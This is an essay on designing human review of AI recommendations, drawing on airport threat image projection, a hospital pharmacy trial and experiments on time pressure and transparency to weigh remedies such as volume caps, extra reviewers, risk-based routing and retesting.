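Airports already insert test cases into live work on a large scale. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun, knife or other banned item to the image of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

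*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, reports that a false threat appears in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a banned item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was false. If it was, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The EU requires extra training for screeners whose hit rate (the share of false threats they detect) is below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their results.

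Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many events it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. Their measure was reliability, the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

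kr/[1 + (k − 1)r]

In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 events to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum when scores affect someone's job, took 159 events, and reaching 0.9 took 357.

By the last half-year, the same three levels required 189, 324 and 728 events, and no screener saw as many as 728. The average hit rate had risen so high that most scores clustered near the top. Screeners may have become more skilled or memorised the false threats, since the airport had to replace only a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. They advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

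The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real banned items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 tests. A screener whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the item, which for a typical screener means finding about 85% of items instead of 79%. This is good evidence that TIP ranks screeners sensibly. But hit rates were higher in TIP than in the covert tests, so a screener who detects 90% of false threats will probably detect less than 90% of real ones.

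One suspected reason is that some of the images look fake. A projected bomb may seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle in a tray where everything else is neatly lined up. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners search for the threats in 600 images from an airport's TIP system. Odd angles made threats easier to find, but they affected only about one image in six, and without them the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The contents of the bags mattered much more. Without the images of fairly empty bags and trays, the detection rate was about 10 points lower, and a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered bag.

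TIP also doesn't measure false alarms. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those rejections were for things like oversized liquids. This matters less if the main worry is hurrying, because high time pressure raised misses more than false alarms (by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0) in the simulated task in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Some evidence also suggests that TIP can reveal the effects of pace. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of TIP data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

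The airport study is better evidence for seeding errors in AI decision support than for any particular number, because its X-ray machines had no automated explosive detection and screeners were searching for threats themselves, not checking advice. At the airport's seeding rate of 2.9%, three reviewers sharing 3,000 recommendations a week would each see 29 seeded errors a week and reach 100 in about three and a half weeks. That is enough to track the team's catch rate but too few to justify disciplining anyone.

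Seeding at that rate would also raise the share of wrong advice from 5% to about 8%. People are more likely to miss rare targets, so airports use TIP partly to make threats less rare. The extra vigilance helps while the seeding continues, but an organisation that stops seeding shouldn't expect the measured catch rate to last. A screener who gets instant feedback that a suspicious item isn't a TIP image has the bag searched, but one who has come to expect only false threats may relax when the system reports no false threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests.

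### Choosing a remedy

If the joint error is too high, the monitoring should show whether people are failing to notice wrong advice, rejecting right advice or deciding too late, because each problem needs a different remedy.

| What the monitoring shows | Remedy to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| People miss errors in busy hours, and decisions can wait | Cap the volume | Delay |
| People miss errors or decide late in busy hours, and decisions can't wait | Add reviewers | Salaries |
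| Time is short, and the AI's errors are concentrated in cases it can identify | Send only risky cases to people | Nobody checks the rest |
| People follow wrong advice even in quiet hours | Ask for their judgment before showing the advice | More time per case |
| People reject too much right advice | Show more of the AI's reasoning | A stronger tendency to agree |
| People still add more harm than they remove | Drop the check | No one to stop an unexpected failure |

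Capping the volume of review directly restores time for checking. Naito proposes capping reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week, and carrying unfinished items over to the next week. Unlike a cap on the number of items, this doesn't force reviewers to rush when the items become harder. It protects the quality of review, but the queue can grow.

In the pharmacy trial, the AI passed at 300 orders an hour and failed at 450. If 450 orders arrive each hour for four hours and the hospital processes only 300 an hour, it will end with a backlog of 600, which is two hours of work. The hospital could clear the backlog during a quiet evening, but some patients can't wait until then.

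Naito suggests plotting workload against records of missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then setting the cap below the point where errors begin to rise. Like any count of discovered errors, these records are unreliable because a hurried team also discovers fewer of its own mistakes. Plotting the results of the random sample would be safer. People whose work has to wait or shrink may also resist a cap. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a limit on the number of claims in an application, then rescinded it two years later after a court challenge.

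Adding a reviewer helps most while the checking curve is steep. At 450 orders an hour, a fourth pharmacist could raise the time for each order from about 16 seconds to 21. Interpolating between the trial's results, this would lower the joint error from about 4.3% to 3.6%, or about three fewer wrong or late decisions for each extra hour of a pharmacist's time. Adding reviewers doesn't reduce errors that checking can't reveal, however long it takes.

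Showing advice only after people have made their own judgment can reduce overreliance, but in the logic-puzzle experiment it added 14 seconds per timed puzzle. This makes it a poor choice for a team short of time, unless the advice appears only when it differs from the person's judgment.

### Sending only risky cases to people

If people check fewer cases, they can spend longer on each. Suppose the three pharmacists check only 40% of the 450 orders an hour. They then have 40 seconds for each order they check, instead of 16. The table applies the catch and override rates from the trial.

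| What the pharmacists check | Wrong advice that gets through, per hour | Right advice overridden or late, per hour | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, 16 seconds each | 10.6 | 8.6 | 4.3% |
| The riskiest 40%, containing 80% of the AI's errors | 8.6 | 2.0 | 2.4% |
| A random 40% | 15.6 | 2.1 | 3.9% |
| Nothing | 22.5 | 0 | 5.0% |

Selecting orders well reduces both the wrong recommendations that get through and the correct ones that pharmacists overturn. Selecting at random also lowers the total error slightly, because pharmacists overturn fewer correct recommendations, but about five more wrong ones get through each hour. If those could poison a patient, the hospital would be worse off. The calculation is also somewhat optimistic about the riskiest orders, because pharmacists probably find them harder too.

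Monitoring that relies on the AI to identify its own errors may work badly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested several ways of choosing between people's answers and those of GPT-5-mini, now an old model, based on how confident each was. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Even perfect selection could have helped only on the 8.9% of questions where people were right and the AI was wrong.

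An organisation should test how it selects cases for review on stored cases before relying on that method, and still check a random sample of the cases that skip review. Otherwise nobody will notice when the AI starts making confident errors on a new kind of case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* makes a similar point about benefit payments. In its simulation, combining AI flags with ordinary review made the results depend less on the AI's detection rate, because ordinary review could find errors in cases the AI hadn't flagged.

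### Showing more of the AI's reasoning

In the uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, showing people more of the reasoning behind the advice made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from having 12 seconds instead of 25. This suggests that people also need time to process an explanation, so adding one may not make up for having too little time to check the advice.

Participants also felt a higher workload when they had 12 seconds. With the fuller display, they rated the system as more trustworthy and easier to use, and were more inclined to agree with its advice. The gain in accuracy came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

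*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a follow-up by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), describes the task. Participants chose between two vehicles by comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each mission gave these factors different weights, and conditions such as rain could change them. The basic display showed how the automation weighted the factors. The fuller display added bar charts of how the automation had calculated each score, so a participant could notice, for example, that it had ignored the rain.

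The 131 students in this study had 25 seconds per mission, and the advice was right 75% of the time. A missed deadline counted as an error, so the results can be used directly in the joint error formula.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (d) | 72% | 73% |
| Right advice rejected or late (f) | 14% | 9% |
| Joint error | 17.5% | 13.5% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

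The fuller display was clearly worth having, but almost all of the improvement came from f. The decision times also help explain why a 12-second limit hurt performance in the earlier experiment. If people took about 11 seconds on average when they had 25, many decisions would have needed more than 12.

The same pattern appeared when *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with the vehicle task, including the one on time pressure. On average, more transparency led people to accept more right advice and agree more readily, but not to reject more wrong advice. Letting people choose the fuller display, which they did for 41% of missions, didn't improve accuracy.

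People can rely on an explanation instead of checking the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify the advice with a calculator, at a small financial cost. Those with the more transparent display used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that the benefit of transparency depends on how well people control their attention, so a display that helps one reviewer may do little for another.

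Confidence labels had a similar problem. In the study with 131 students, half received advice labeled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice with the "somewhat" label and 64% with the "highly" label, but they also rejected more right advice with the "somewhat" label. Overall, the labels did not change accuracy. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) likewise found no gain in accuracy from feedback meant to help people calibrate their trust.

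The fuller display is therefore a good remedy when people reject too much correct advice, which is often the larger problem with an accurate AI. If people miss dangerous errors because they have only 12 seconds, these experiments give little reason to expect that more explanation will fix that. The experiments don't rule out other designs, because most participants were novices and the display explained the automation's calculation rather than pointing to independent evidence.

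### When the AI is better than its checkers

A person checking an aid's output sometimes makes the result worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) had people search for target letters in a simulated medical task with a highly reliable aid. People using the aid did worse than the aid would have done alone at every level of time pressure.

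In the pharmacy trial, checking at 8 seconds per order produced a joint error of 6.3%, compared with 5.0% for accepting everything. By the condition for when checking helps, a check at that speed would reduce error only if the AI were wrong on more than about 8.6% of orders. The hospital could drop the check during the busiest hours, provided it keeps sampling orders to measure the AI's error rate and restores the check if that rate approaches 8.6%.

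Before dropping a check, I would want the comparison to come from people working at the real pace and to weight errors by harm. The organisation should also have tried giving people more time or fewer cases. Someone must still be able to stop the system when it fails in a new way, because a trial can't measure failures that haven't happened yet. For high-risk systems in the EU, the arrangement without the check must also meet the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act once they apply.

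The opposite remedy is to keep the people and remove the AI. In the simulated luggage task, people were right 88.3% of the time without the automation and 86.3% with it. An organisation should drop the AI if, at the required pace, people working alone make fewer errors than either the AI alone or people using the AI.

Naito objects to the idea that a nominal check is acceptable as long as the AI errs less often than people. Naito argues that where errors cause severe harm, the absolute number of failures matters, and that number can rise if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If volume triples from 1,000 to 3,000 cases, an AI that was wrong on 5% of them must cut its error rate to about 1.7% to keep the total at 50 errors. This is a good argument against unlimited volume, but it leaves out what would have happened to the 2,000 additional cases without the AI. If they were patients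 who would otherwise have received no diagnosis, more errors could still mean less harm.

Responsibility for errors can't pass to the AI. Naito assumes that a human reviewer or the deploying organisation answers for them, and cites the "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame without having real control. A pharmacist with 8 seconds per order is close to that position. I think the fairest rule is that responsibility follows control over the conditions. A reviewer who had enough time and ignored clear evidence should answer for that decision, but managers should answer for the misses if they set a pace at which their own trial showed that people miss most errors. An organisation that drops the check should name the person who approved this and publish the error rate they accepted. Liability law may allocate the blame differently.

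### When to run the timed test again

Monitoring can reveal problems at the current pace, but not how people will perform at a pace they haven't worked at. The organisation should therefore run a new timed test before changing the model, volume or staffing beyond what the last test covered.

A model update needs testing even when it makes the AI more accurate. Suppose an update halves the AI's error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but the remaining errors are more plausible, so pharmacists with 16 seconds catch 40% of them instead of 53%. If they still override 2% of right advice, the joint error falls from 4.3% to about 3.5%. Accepting every recommendation would now give 2.5%, so the pharmacists' check, which used to reduce errors overall, now increases them. Changes to the display, the alert threshold or what happens when time runs out can also change d and f, so they should count as changes to the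 model.

The organisation should use volume in the busiest hour, not the yearly total, to decide when to retest. If the system passed at 300 orders an hour, a plan to handle 400 needs a new test even if the average stays below 300. Losing one of three reviewers reduces the checking time per order as much as raising the volume by half. Replacing experienced reviewers with new ones leaves the checking time unchanged but may lower the catch rate, so the organisation should also decide in advance how much turnover requires a new test.

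A repeat test can be smaller than the first because it needs to cover only the new pace, but the pass rule should stay the same. Testing twenty pharmacists with and without the AI would take about 56 hours in total, compared with 280 for the full trial. Until the system passes, the hospital should keep the old model or the old volume. If a security fault forces an immediate update, the hospital can process fewer orders per hour and re-examine a larger random sample until the test is done.
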